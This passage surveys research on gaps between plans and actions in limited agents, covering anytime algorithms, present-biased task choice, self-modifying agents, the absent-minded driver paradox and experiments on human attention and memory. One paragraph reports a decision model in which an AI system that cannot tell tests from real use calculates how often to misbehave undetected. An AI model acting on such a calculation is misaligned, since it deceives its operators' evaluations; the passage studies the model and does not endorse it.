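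Running, untying and pulling take 34 steps in total, so Dudley spent 8 steps only thinking. If the train had been due at step 40, he would have been too late to save Nell, though a rescuer who could plan instantly would have saved her. He would have had little warning, because at step 4 the rescue looked as though it would be over by step 13.

Dudley counts the time he spends deciding how to plan only as it passes. Because he does not estimate that time in advance, he avoids the regress that arises in Good's standard.

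He can still miss a deadline that he expected to meet. The world may change unexpectedly, or an action may take its usual time and fail. Neither is a plan-action gap, because the first involves new information and the second is like the case of the shop with no soap. But an action may also take longer than he expected, so that he is still working on the knots when he had planned to be pulling Nell clear.

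A conditional plan protects Dudley to some extent. He cannot see from a distance which knots the villain used. He can untie two common kinds in 2 steps each, and cutting the ropes takes 8. He therefore plans to look at the knots when he arrives, brings a knife in case he needs it, and allows 8 steps. He will be following his plan whatever he finds, but he has to consider every case in advance and reserve time for the slowest.

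### When to stop thinking

In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) imagine a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and the robot has to classify each object after it comes into view and before it reaches the end, because "having the right answer too late is tantamount to not having it at all". The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right. But objects arrive at irregular intervals, so it sometimes has plenty of time and sometimes very little.

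Dean and Boddy proposed what they called anytime algorithms. Such an algorithm returns an answer whenever it is interrupted, and its answers improve the longer it runs. It can also be suspended and resumed with almost no overhead. For example, a robot facing several objects on a conveyor belt can divide its time into short slices and give each slice to the object whose answer would improve most. They show that this comes close to the best possible schedule when returns diminish, meaning that each additional slice improves an answer by less than the one before.

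A simple example shows where an agent should stop. A driver could leave immediately on a route that takes 40 minutes longer than the best one. Each minute of planning halves the excess, but also makes her leave a minute later. If she plans for $t$ minutes, she arrives

$$t + \frac{40}{2^t}$$

minutes later than a driver who knew the best route from the start. That is 40 minutes if she does not plan at all, 8 after three minutes of planning, 6.5 after four, 6.25 after five and 6.6 after six. She should therefore stop after five minutes, when another minute would save her less than a minute of driving.

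She sets off on a route that is still 1.25 minutes longer than the best one. If she keeps thinking at the traffic lights, she may find a better route and switch to it, although nothing on the road has changed. So an agent that stops thinking at exactly the right moment can still act differently from how it planned.

In 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing. Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to do. The driver had an easy case because she knew in advance how fast her route would improve. When an algorithm's progress varies from one problem to the next, the agent can check how good its current answer is to decide whether to continue. *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* (1996) describes a way to do this that accounts for errors in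 the check and the time it takes. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the harder problem of controlling a system that contains several anytime algorithms.

Checks of this kind can mislead, because a plan that looks better to the planner may be worse in practice. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) studies planners that repeatedly refine an action to lower its computed cost. Its proof constructs pairs of problems in which the computed cost falls identically but the real chance of success peaks at different points. A stopping rule based only on the computed cost must stop at the same point in both problems, so it misses the peak in at least one. The danger is presumably greatest when the planner's model is poor, since further refinement may then fit the plan to the model's mistakes.

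A planner may not know its deadline until it has finished planning, because the deadline depends on what the plan contains. A plan that begins with the nine o'clock train is useless at five past nine, but one that begins with a later bus is still good. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023) therefore gives each unfinished plan an uncertain deadline and examines how to divide computing time to maximize the chance of finishing some plan before it expires. At ten to nine, the planner may do better to work on the bus plan, even if the train would be faster.

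In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose how long to plan in versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake that keep running while it plans. At each decision, a small neural network picks a planning time of one to four frames. A search algorithm then looks for a good move while a fast policy that doesn't plan ahead plays the game. The search also simulates the fast policy's moves, so it chooses a move for the position the game will have reached when the search ends. This keeps the plan from being out of date by the time it is ready, provided the program can simulate the game perfectly, as it could here.

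In Tetris the program with the gate averaged 45.6 over 100 games, compared with 27.6 with the best fixed thinking time. The gains were smaller in Pac-Man (2,370 against 2,149) and Snake (16.5 against 14.9). In Pac-Man the program reacted at once when a ghost was close and took longest to choose a move when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris it moved quickly on a nearly empty board, where almost any placement will do, and took longer on a crowded one.

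Muppidi and colleagues warn that an agent that plans how long to plan can paralyse itself. Their program avoids this, much as a bounded-optimal program would, because its gate is trained beforehand, so using it takes a tiny fraction of the time a search takes.

### Acting on part of a plan

An agent that runs out of time can also plan the first part of its route, carry that out, and then plan again from where it ends up. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) turned this into an exact model in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. One of their test problems is a maze with locked doors, keys that each open one door, and three gems, one of which the agent wants.

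At every time step the agent does the following:

1. It checks whether its current plan contains an action for the situation it is in. If so, it takes that action and does no further thinking.
2. If the plan has run out, or the agent is in a situation that the plan did not foresee, it draws a random search budget, which is the number of positions it will examine before it stops.
3. It searches until it has used up the budget, and adds the path to the last position it selected to its plan. That position may be well short of the goal.
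4. It acts on the extended plan until it needs to search again.

The budget follows a negative binomial distribution, as if the planner had a 5% chance of receiving a stop signal after each position and stopped at the second signal. With these numbers, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used in their main tests, the planner examines 38 positions on average, but sometimes only a few.

The search is a noisy version of A\*, a standard method that always examines next the position with the lowest estimated total cost. For a position $s$ and goal $g$ this estimate is $f(s,g) = c(s) + h(s,g)$, the cost of getting to $s$ plus a rough guess at the cost from there to the goal. The noisy version picks a position at random, with probability

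$$P(s) \propto \exp\left(-f(s,g)/\gamma\right),$$

so it usually picks a promising one. The larger $\gamma$ is, the more random the search.

This agent can make mistakes that look familiar. In one maze it sets off with one key, then has to turn back for a second key that it needed all along. In another it uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, when it should have collected two other keys first. It can't undo that mistake, so it never gets the gem.

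Yet it carries out every plan it makes. It searches again only when it finishes a plan or meets a situation the plan did not cover, and actions in these mazes always have the expected effect. Turning back for the second key does not break an earlier plan, because the agent had not yet planned that part of the route. The controllers in the previous section replanned after every action, so they kept dropping plans that still had steps left. The size of the gap between plan and action therefore depends partly on when an agent replans, even if it plans equally badly each time.

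Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built the model to help a program infer what an agent wants from what it does. They showed eight people ten runs through the maze, six of them with detours or failures, and asked them at regular intervals which gem the agent was after. Their program's answers had a correlation of 0.89 with the people's average answers. The correlation was only 0.51 for a rival program, which assumed the agent knew the best route but made random slips in its actions. In the run where the agent turned back for a key, the rival program tended to treat the turn as another slip and kept favouring the wrong gem.

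These results concern how people think others plan, which may differ from how people plan. The program also did well on routes that five people had produced. Three quarters of the way through a run, it ranked the right goal first in 79% of the maze problems and 73% of a set of word puzzles with blocks. But it scored 80% on both when the routes came from a perfect planner, so its success with human routes is little evidence that people plan in this piecemeal way. The experiments also didn't measure how often anyone departed from a plan.

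### Solving the same problem again

Consider a driver who chooses between two routes of nearly equal length. Her way of comparing them is rough, and each time she uses it she picks route A with probability 0.6 and route B with probability 0.4, whatever she picked before. She solves the problem in the evening, again at breakfast and again as she gets into the car. The probability that she picks the same route all three times is

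$$0.6^3 + 0.4^3 = 0.216 + 0.064 = 0.28.$$

In the other 72% of cases she changes her plan at least once, even though her tastes and information stay the same. If she solved the problem ten times, she would give the same answer all ten times in less than 1% of cases.

Changing her mind at breakfast takes only some extra thinking, but it doesn't help her, since her last answer is no more likely to be A than her first. Changing her mind halfway along route A could waste a lot of time, because she then has to drive back.

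A series of such changes can raise the total cost by far more than the error in any one answer does. *Present-Biased Optimization* (Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach, 2021) analyses agents that have to complete a set of tasks at the lowest total cost. At each stage the agent finds a set of tasks that would finish the job, does the one with the lowest cost, and solves the remaining problem afresh. Because of its present bias, it multiplies all later costs by a factor $\beta$, which is less than 1. Its calculations may also be inexact, so the solution it finds can have a cost, as the agent counts it, of up to $\alpha$ times the lowest available, where $\alpha$ is at least 1.

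In a simplified version of one of their examples, a student has to learn twelve topics. A short guide covers one topic and takes a day. A thick book covers all the topics she has left and takes three days. Her calculations are exact, so $\alpha = 1$, but $\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so she gives half weight to tasks she would start later. Starting the book now counts as 3 days. Reading a guide today and the book afterwards counts as $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 = 2.5$ days, so she reads a guide and plans to start the book tomorrow. The next day she makes the same comparison and reads another guide. She continues this way and finishes after twelve days, when the book would have taken three.

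Rough calculation can produce the same result without any present bias ($\beta = 1$). Suppose the student accepts any plan that takes at most a third longer than the best one, so that $\alpha = \tfrac{4}{3}$. Reading a guide and then the book takes four days instead of three, which is just acceptable. If she happens to find that plan each morning, she reads a guide each day and again takes twelve days. (When only two or three topics are left, guides are as good as the book or better.) She takes four times as long as she needed to, even though each of her plans was at most a third longer than the best one.

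Fomin and colleagues prove that a simple restriction prevents this. The agent may solve the problem again at each stage, but it may choose only tasks that appeared in all of its earlier solutions. Its total cost is then at most $\alpha/\beta$ times the lowest possible cost. Without the restriction, they can guarantee only $\alpha k$ times the lowest cost, where $k$ is the number of tasks the agent ends up doing.

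The proof is short. Call the agent's first solution $S_0$, the set of tasks it finally does $S$, and the lowest possible cost $\text{OPT}$. Because of the restriction, every task in $S$ was already in $S_0$, so $S$ costs no more than $S_0$. The agent may have underestimated the cost of $S_0$, but at worst it multiplied every cost by $\beta$. The true cost of $S_0$ is therefore at most $1/\beta$ times what the agent thought. And what the agent thought was at most $\alpha$ times its biased cost for the best solution, which is no more than $\text{OPT}$. Writing $c$ for true cost and $c_\beta$ for cost as the agent counts it,

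$$c(S) \le c(S_0) \le \frac{1}{\beta}\, c_\beta(S_0) \le \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\text{OPT}.$$

(The paper's introduction gives the bound as $\beta$ times the optimum. That must be a slip, since $\beta$ is less than 1 and nothing costs less than the optimum.)

Under the restriction, both versions of the student read one guide and then have to start the book, because her first plan contained no other guides. Both finish in four days. The same proof gives a bound of six days for the present-biased student and exactly four for the unbiased one.

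The restriction only stops the agent from doing worse than its first solution. If that solution was poor, the agent may be stuck with most of it, and has to pass up better ideas it has later. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how good later ideas tend to be, which is part of the wider question of when a limited agent should reconsider.

### Small errors in an agent that can change itself

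The student at least uses the same method every day, whereas an agent that can change how it chooses might leave its future self with a worse method. Everitt and several co-authors proved in 2016 that a perfect optimiser loses nothing by being able to modify itself, if it foresees the effects of a modification and judges them by its present goals.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent is only nearly perfect. At each step their agent chooses an action and also the policy that will make the next choice. It receives a utility between 0 and 1 per step and multiplies utility by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay, so the most it can get is $1/(1-\gamma)$. The agent's choices at the start are within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, measured in expected discounted utility. The expected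 loss from step $t$ onwards, measured from the viewpoint of that step, can then be as large as about

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

This is because a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start. An error of $\varepsilon$ at the start therefore allows a loss of up to $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ at step $t$, and this limit grows exponentially with $t$ until it reaches the largest possible loss.

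With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent can earn at most 10, so its error at the start is 1%. The possible loss grows to about 1 after 22 steps and to the full 10 by step 45. In the worst case, an agent that chooses a new policy at each step earns 1 per step for the first 44 steps and nothing after that. Discounted to the start, this loss is less than 0.1. If the agent were still following its original policy at step 45, it would go on earning 1 per step. Its behavior therefore departs from its first policy even though its goals have not changed.

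Errors of knowledge do not grow in this way. An agent that optimises perfectly but is slightly wrong about its goals, its environment or the right discount factor loses some value. But it still takes the actions it judges best, and it has no reason to adopt a policy that looks worse to it. Tětek and colleagues show that the bound on its loss is the same at every step, whether or not it can modify itself.

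The exponential loss is a worst case. The theorem limits the size of the agent's error but assumes nothing about how errors are distributed, so an agent whose errors are random and mostly small might do much better. The model assumes that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time, that nobody corrects it, and that self-modification neither affects the environment directly nor brings any utility or penalty of its own. It also assumes a clear boundary between the agent and its environment, which real systems may not have.

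How much the designers lose depends on why the agent discounts the future. If they really care that little about step 45, they have lost less than 0.1. But Tětek and colleagues point out that designers may introduce a discount factor only because optimising the long-term future takes too much computation. In that case, a discount factor meant only to make planning feasible has led the agent to ignore nearly all of the loss when it made its plan.

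## Limited memory and the absent-minded driver

The agents in the last two sections could not see far enough ahead or ran out of time to think, but they knew where they were and what they had already done. An agent with imperfect recall loses information it once had, sometimes including information about its own earlier actions. Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, give an everyday example. The mothers of two of them take a daily pill for blood pressure and often can't remember whether they have taken today's. (Forgetting that one meant to take a pill at all is a different failure.)

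Game theorists describe such cases with information sets, which are groups of situations that an agent cannot tell apart, so its plan has to prescribe the same action for all of them. With the pill, the set contains two situations on the same day, one before the pill and one after it. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) named this kind of forgetting absent-mindedness and found that it can make an agent want to drop the best plan it could have made.

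### The drive home

A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both exits, he cannot turn back and has to sleep at a motel, which is worth 1. He is absent-minded and knows it. At an exit, he won't be able to tell whether it is the first or the second, and he has no way of keeping notes.

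If he plans to leave at an exit, he will leave at the first one and get 0. If he plans to drive on, he will pass both and get 1. So he plans to drive on.

His plan takes him past both exits on every trip, so when he comes to an exit, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either. Leaving there seems to be worth $\tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times 4 = 2$, twice as much as the motel. He now wants to change his plan, even though his tastes are the same as they were in the bar and he has learned nothing, since he was certain all along that he would reach an exit.

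If the driver thinks longer, he may change his mind again. If he had already been at an exit, he would have reasoned the same way and left the highway there, so he concludes that he must be at the first exit and should drive on. Piccione and Rubinstein call this reasoning circular.

A driver who can randomise does better. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, he gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and reaches the motel with probability $p^2$, so the plan is worth

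$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

Tossing a coin at each exit brings him 1.25. The best he can do is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. (Randomising of this kind helps only absent-minded agents. For everyone else, as Isbell proved in 1957, some plan without it does at least as well.)

But he still seems to have a reason to change the plan. Suppose he makes the trip 900 times and continues with probability 2/3. He comes to the first exit 900 times and to the second about 600 times, so when he finds himself at an exit, the probability that it is the first is 0.6. If he can now reset $p$ for this exit and any later one, he expects

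$$0.6\,(4p - 3p^2) + 0.4\,(4 - 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p - 1.8p^2.$$

This is highest at $p = 1/3$, where it equals 1.8. Keeping to 2/3 is worth only 1.6.

If he acted on this at every exit, he would average $4 \times \tfrac13 - 3 \times \tfrac19 = 1$ per trip, which is less than the 4/3 he planned for. The figure of 1.8 assumes that he got past the first exit under the old plan and the new plan applies only from now on. But if he reasons this way at the second exit, he would have reasoned the same way at the first and been less likely to get past it.

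He would not keep the new plan either. If he continues with probability 1/3, then an exit he comes to is the first with probability 0.75, and he would now rather continue with probability 1/2. Further revisions bring him to 4/9, the only probability he would never want to change. That plan is worth about 1.19, 11% less than the best one. So the driver's best plan differs from his only dynamically consistent plan, whereas with perfect recall the best plans and the dynamically consistent ones are the same.

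### Only the exit he is at

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, found the example provocative and valuable but denied that it contains a paradox. They objected to letting the driver reset his whole strategy, because at an exit he can decide only what to do there. But he also knows that he reasons the same way at both exits. He should therefore look for a choice that is good at this exit, assuming he makes the same choice at the other.

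The plan of 2/3 passes this test. Suppose the driver assumes that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he is at the first exit and continues, he will get home with probability 1/3 and end up at the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 2 on average. If he is at the second exit, continuing with probability $p$ is worth $4(1-p) + p = 4 - 3p$. In total he expects

$$0.6\,(2p) + 0.4\,(4 - 3p) = 1.6$$

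whatever $p$ is. He can't gain by deviating, so the plan stands.

This support for the plan is fairly weak, because leaving for certain would also be worth 1.6. At the exit he has no reason to abandon the plan, but apart from the plan he has no reason to continue with probability 2/3 either. But 2/3 is the only value that passes the test. If he expected to continue at the other exit with a higher probability, he would do better to leave at this one, and if he expected a lower probability, he would do better to continue.

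Piccione and Rubinstein's paper proves that a best plan always passes this test, a result they worked out partly in discussions with Aumann. But the proof needs the driver to be able to randomise. If he can't, no plan passes. His best plan is to drive on, but when he reaches an exit and assumes he drives on at the other one, leaving is worth 2 and driving on is worth 1. A plan to leave fails too, because he would then be sure that he is at the first exit, and driving on just once would get him home. Aumann and colleagues guessed that everyone would agree that this case "is not particularly interesting". Piccione and Rubinstein think it shows the paradox in full strength, since people don't always have a way to randomise.

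The driver values the same plan at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 at an exit because he values it once per trip in the bar, but once at each exit he reaches on the road. On 300 of the 900 trips, he leaves at the first exit and gets nothing. On the other 600, he reaches both exits, so he values the plan twice, and he gets 2 on average. Those 600 trips therefore account for 1,200 of the 1,500 valuations made at exits, and the average payoff per valuation is $1{,}200 \times 2 / 1{,}500 = 1.6$.

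*The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), a companion note by Aumann and his co-authors, turns this effect into a bet. A passenger rides in a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each exit, and he can't tell the exits apart. At the start and at each exit, someone offers him a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start the probability of that is 1/4, so buying would lose him $5 on average. At an exit he thinks it is the first with probability 2/3, which makes the probability of passing both

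$$\tfrac23 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac13,$$

and the ticket is now a good buy. He knew at the start that he would reach an exit, yet he refuses the ticket at the start and buys it there.

The passenger is not making a mistake. If he buys at every exit, he gains $5 per trip on average, because he holds two tickets whenever the car gets through. He could have worked this out at the start, and would then have planned to buy only at the exits. So an agent's valuations can change without new information and he can still act as he planned. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* similarly concludes that the driver's evaluation of his plan changes at the exit, but that he only appears to have a reason to abandon it.

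### Which assumption to give up

The paradox arises only if the driver makes a plan beforehand, reviews it at an exit, and can change what he will do at later exits. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) pointed out in their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, that each critic rejects a different one of these assumptions.

Aumann and colleagues accept that the driver plans and reviews his plan, but deny that he controls what he does at any exit except the one he is at. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed that the driver reviews his plan only at the first exit. He then knows where he is, and his calculation gives the same result as it did in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein found this hard to understand. If the driver can infer from his wish to change the plan that he has not been at an exit before, he should also be able to infer something when he has no such wish.

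Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, rejected the model, arguing that a properly formulated decision problem never puts two points on the same path into one information set. He replaced the driver with two agents who want the same thing, are equally likely to face the first exit, and do not control each other. His version has no planning stage. The only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike has each continuing with probability 2/3, so the paradox does not arise.

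Piccione and Rubinstein replied that this is a different problem. Gilboa's two agents have another equilibrium, in which one always leaves and the other always continues. Half the time the one who continues comes first and they get home, so their average payoff is 2. The driver can't do that, because he can't plan to behave differently at two exits that look the same to him. Piccione and Rubinstein also doubted that anyone would think about the drive this way.

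Piccione and Rubinstein thought that the driver should obviously follow the plan he made in the bar, but they had no settled view on what is wrong with the reasoning that leads him to abandon it. They objected to treating any one set of assumptions as the only correct one. Aumann and colleagues had dismissed control over the other exit as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein asked what equally mysterious process leads the driver to believe that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do when he next faces exactly the same situation.

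They also described a variant in which the driver does control his later choice. At each exit he runs a program that computes the rational strategy. Before acting on the answer, he can type N to replace the program with one that makes him continue with some fixed probability at this exit and any later one. Suppose that probability is 1/3, the original program's answer is 2/3, and he has never typed N before. Then typing N is worth 1.8 and keeping the original program is worth 1.6, as in the sums above.

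The offer that seems to create a serious difficulty for Aumann and colleagues also changes the problem. If the driver erases the program at the first exit, it is still missing at the second, and its absence works like a small piece of memory. If he hears about the offer in the bar, his best plan is to type N a quarter of the time. This plan is worth 1.375, more than he could get without the offer. When he comes to an exit and sees the question, typing N and keeping the program are worth the same, so his best plan passes the test again.

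### Forgetting the facts and keeping the instruction

Forgetting can disrupt a plan even when the agent never confuses two points on the same path. Piccione and Rubinstein give an abstract example, which is easier to follow as a story.

A woman's parcel is equally likely to be at the north depot or the south depot. She will learn which in the morning and forget by evening. She can order a delivery in the morning, which is worth 2 to her if the parcel is in the north and 1 if it is in the south. Or she can collect it in the evening, which is worth 3 from the north depot, 4 from the south, and nothing if she drives to the wrong one. Her best plan is to order a delivery if the parcel is in the north, to collect it otherwise, and to drive south whenever she collects. This plan is worth 3 on average.

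Suppose the parcel turns out to be in the north. Collecting it would now be worth 3 and having it delivered only 2, so she would like to change both parts of her plan and drive north in the evening. She gains by changing the plan if she later forgets where the parcel is but remembers the instruction "drive north". If she forgets both, she drives south and gets nothing.

The economist Pierpaolo Battigalli argued that an agent cannot change its instructions for a later situation that the original plan already covers. Piccione and Rubinstein replied with the example of an officer who can see the enemy and may be unable to describe the position to the artillery, but can still send a message telling them to fire. Their reply seems right, though an agent that knows its instructions will persist can use them from the start. The woman would then plan to collect the parcel from whichever depot has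 it, average 3.5, and have no reason to change anything.

### Drivers in the laboratory

Levati and colleagues tested whether people's choices change between the bar and the exit. They had 144 students in Jena play a version of the drive on a computer. In the planning phase each student saw 56 maps with various payoffs and colours. For each map the student filled an urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew a ball at each exit.

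In the action phase, each map appeared twice, mixed in with other maps, and the students filled an urn each time, for 144 decisions in all. For half the students, the urn from a map's first appearance applied to the first exit and the urn from its second appearance to the second exit. With so many similar maps, they could rarely tell whether they had seen one before. For the other half, the computer assigned the two urns to the exits at random, so even a perfect memory would not have helped. Half the students in each group also guessed which exit they were at and bet on the guess.

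One map had the original driver's payoffs multiplied by ten, so the best plan was to continue with a probability of 67%. The students chose these average probabilities:

| Version | When planning | At the exits |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded memory, with guesses | 78% | 44% |
| Overloaded memory, no guesses | 77% | 53% |
| Random assignment, with guesses | 74% | 69% |
| Random assignment, no guesses | 80% | 76% |

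On all ten maps whose highest payoff was at the second exit, in all four versions, students continued less often at the exits than they had planned to. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 35 of these 40 comparisons. The 80% and 76% in the table are among the exceptions. On average, the probability of continuing fell to 69% of its planned level with overloaded memory and to 85% with random assignment.

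The students with overloaded memory had some good reasons to change their choices. A map that appears early is probably appearing for the first time, so it makes sense to continue more often early and less often later. Some students also remembered a few maps. The version with random assignment is therefore the cleaner test. In that version, a driver who starts from the best plan and resets his whole strategy would go from continuing 67% of the time to 33%. The students moved in the same direction, but only by four or five percentage points on the map with the driver's payoffs.

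The students may also have moved because, as Levati and colleagues suspect, people partly behave as if they knew where they were. Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis doesn't predict this. The exits were assigned at random, so students had only an even chance of guessing theirs correctly. Yet on the driver's map they continued with a probability of 75% when they guessed that they were at the first exit and 59% when they guessed the second. On another map, the best plan is to leave at the first exit, and continuing is right only for someone who knows that he is at the second. Students planned to continue on that map only 2% of the time but did so 23% of the time.

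Some of the difference could also come from tiredness or changing habits, because every student planned first and acted afterwards in a session of about two hours. Among students with random assignment and no guesses, the probability of continuing fell by about 13 percentage points over the action phase alone. The experiment shows a gap between plan and action under absent-mindedness, but does not establish its cause.

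### Finding the best plan

The driver needs only a line of algebra to find his best plan. Larger problems with imperfect recall are much harder, as Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) show in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. The value of a plan is always a polynomial in the probabilities that the plan sets, like the driver's $4p - 3p^2$, and the paper also shows how to turn any polynomial into a decision problem with imperfect recall. A polynomial in many variables may have many peaks, and finding the highest is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it in a reasonable time for every large problem. This is true even when the agent has only one information set and no path is longer than three steps. With perfect recall, the time an agent needs to find the best plan grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

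A more modest aim is to find a stable plan, one that passes Aumann and colleagues' test at every point the agent reaches. No small change in the probabilities of such a plan improves its value at first order, so a computer can search for one by starting from any plan and making small improvements until it can find no more. This search finds an approximately stable plan fairly quickly, though Tewolde and colleagues give evidence that very high precision is hard to reach.

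But a stable plan may be a poor one. Suppose someone hides a key in the morning and by evening has forgotten where. Finding it in the safe is worth 2 to her, finding it in the drawer is worth 1, and looking in the wrong place is worth nothing. The plan to hide the key in the drawer and look there is stable, because if she changes only the hiding place or only the search, she won't find the key. She would have to change both to get the 2.

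*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares algorithms on 61 problems, some with millions of possible situations. In some of the problems, an agent searches a network for suitable people, such as blood donors, and must forget everyone unsuitable to protect their privacy. Others are randomly generated. In the rest, operators test an AI system before deploying it, and the system can't tell a test from real use or remember earlier tests.

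In a simple problem of this last kind, the system gets 10 for misbehaving in real use, 1 for behaving well, and nothing if it fails a test. The operators test it with probability 4/5, and if it passes, they test it again with probability 4/5. If it behaves well with probability $g$ each time, its plan is worth

$$(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g^2)(10 - 9g).$$

The best plan is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth 2.43. Always misbehaving is worth only 2, but it is stable, because passing one test gains the system little if it will probably face another and fail it. A method that improves the plan in small steps ends up always misbehaving only if it starts with $g$ below about 0.02.

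Tewolde and colleagues first tried Gurobi, a commercial solver that is guaranteed to find the best plan if it finishes. It finished on only 17 of the 61 problems within the time limit, which was usually four hours. On one small search problem, Gurobi took 2 minutes and 40 seconds, while methods that look for a stable plan reached the same value in a fraction of a second.

The most successful of these methods belong to a family called regret matching, which game theorists have used to build strong poker programs. These methods track how much better each action would have done than the plan, and shift probability towards the actions with the largest totals. One version reached a stable plan on 55 problems and matched the best value that any method found on 43. Ordinary gradient ascent, which steps in the direction of steepest improvement, reached a stable plan on 44 and matched the best value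 on 27, even though Tewolde and colleagues tried four step sizes on each problem and kept the fastest. A more elaborate gradient method called AMSGrad reached a stable plan on 60 problems but matched the best value on only 37.

The faster methods found an equally good plan on most of the problems that Gurobi solved. On a random problem with about 7,000 situations, however, the best plan was worth 0.53 and the faster methods found plans worth only about 0.50. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed problems in which all of these methods are very likely to end up with a plan close to the worst possible.

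The stable plan an agent finds can depend on the plan it starts from. If it starts from a random plan each time it reconsiders the problem, it may settle on one stable plan on Monday and another on Friday, like the driver in the previous section who kept comparing two nearly equal routes. For example, someone may plan on Monday to use the drawer, hide the key there, and then look in the safe after working out the plan again.

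## How well people predict their own attention, memory and speed

A shopper who puts an empty soap box in her bag as a reminder to buy more knows that she forgets things. People who know their own limits can take precautions like this. Psychologists and economists have tested how well people know their limits by recording what they plan or expect to do and comparing it with what they later do.

A plan is different from a forecast. Someone may intend to mail a rebate form and rightly give herself only a 30% chance of doing it. If she never mails it, her action differs from her plan, but she knew that was likely. If she gave herself an 80% chance, she was probably also overconfident. Some of the experiments below measure the gap between plan and action and others measure overconfidence, and the two are easy to confuse.

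### Dividing attention between two games

Avoyan, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Planned vs. Actual Attention*, had 62 students at New York University look at twelve pairs of simple games. In each game, the student and an opponent both choose one of two options, and a table shows what each will earn. The student saw each pair for 10 seconds, then had another 10 seconds to decide how to split her thinking time between the two games, without knowing the total. To make the plan matter, she later had to play one of the pairs within the times she had chosen. She played the other eleven without a time limit, while an eye-tracker recorded how long she looked at each game.

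The students' planned shares were almost uncorrelated with their actual shares (a correlation of −0.017 across all eleven pairs), and 74% of the students were off by more than 10 percentage points on average.

The 74% figure is weaker evidence of poor prediction than it seems. Judging by the average time students spent on each game, someone who planned an even split for every pair would have been off by about 12 points on average. An error of 10 points is therefore about what one would expect from a student who never looked at the games. The correlation is more informative, because it suggests that looking at the games for ten seconds didn't help students plan.

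Avoyan and colleagues attribute the mismatch to what students noticed at each stage. Students planned to spend more time on games with large payoffs, but when playing, they spent more time on games that were hard to work out. In one game, for example, the first option paid 800 or 900 points and the second paid 700 whatever the opponent did, so the first was always better. Another game paid at most 400 points, but the better option depended on the opponent's choice, and the opponent's better option depended on the student's. Students spent an average of 4.7 seconds on the first game and 10.7 on the second.

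Avoyan and colleagues measured a game's difficulty by counting the options a rational player could sensibly choose against a rational opponent. A game with two such options got about 8 percentage points more of the actual time than a game with one, but no more of the planned time. This estimate is less certain than its small standard error suggests, because it comes from only eleven pairs of games, and it falls to about 4 points in some versions of the analysis. Payoffs still mattered during play, as students spent longer on games whose worst outcome was better.

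The 10-second limit probably explains much of the result. Students needed about 16 seconds to play a pair of games, and Avoyan and colleagues deliberately allowed less time for planning, because a student who had already solved both games would not have needed a plan. With a minute to plan, she could have solved them and reported how long each took. The experiment did not include such a condition, so it does not show how quickly plans improve with more time. But planning is useful only if it is quicker than doing the task, and people often have to judge a task by its surface features.

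The mismatch is better described as a bad forecast than as a broken intention, because nobody held the students to their plans when they played without a time limit. Whether a bad forecast would hurt them depends on the game. In a second experiment, 40 other students had a minute for each game and could change their choice at any time. In a game where both players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the share choosing the second option rose from 15% in the first second to 55% in the last. In a game with the same payoffs for the student, but where both players preferred the same outcome, the share fell from 7% to zero. Too little time would therefore change many people's choices in the first game and hardly anyone's in the second.

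### Remembering to act

The absent-minded driver forgets what he has already done, but people also fail at prospective memory, which is remembering to do what they intended at the right time. It can fail within seconds. Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues tested this in *Forgetting of Intentions in Demanding Situations Is Rapid* (2003). They had in mind pilots and air traffic controllers, who often think of a task they must do but have to finish another first.

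In the first of three experiments, 40 people worked through short computer tasks, such as arithmetic and trivia questions, that changed every minute. Now and then the screen turned red, which meant they should press a certain key, but only after the current task ended, 5, 15 or 40 seconds later. During these delays, half of them also had to listen to a stream of digits and press a counter whenever they heard two odd ones in a row.

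People without the digits remembered to press the key 92% of the time, and people with them 76%. The length of the delay made no measurable difference. But a 15-second interruption during the longest delay reduced the success rate from 90% to 58% for people without the digits, and only from 75% to 70% for people with them.

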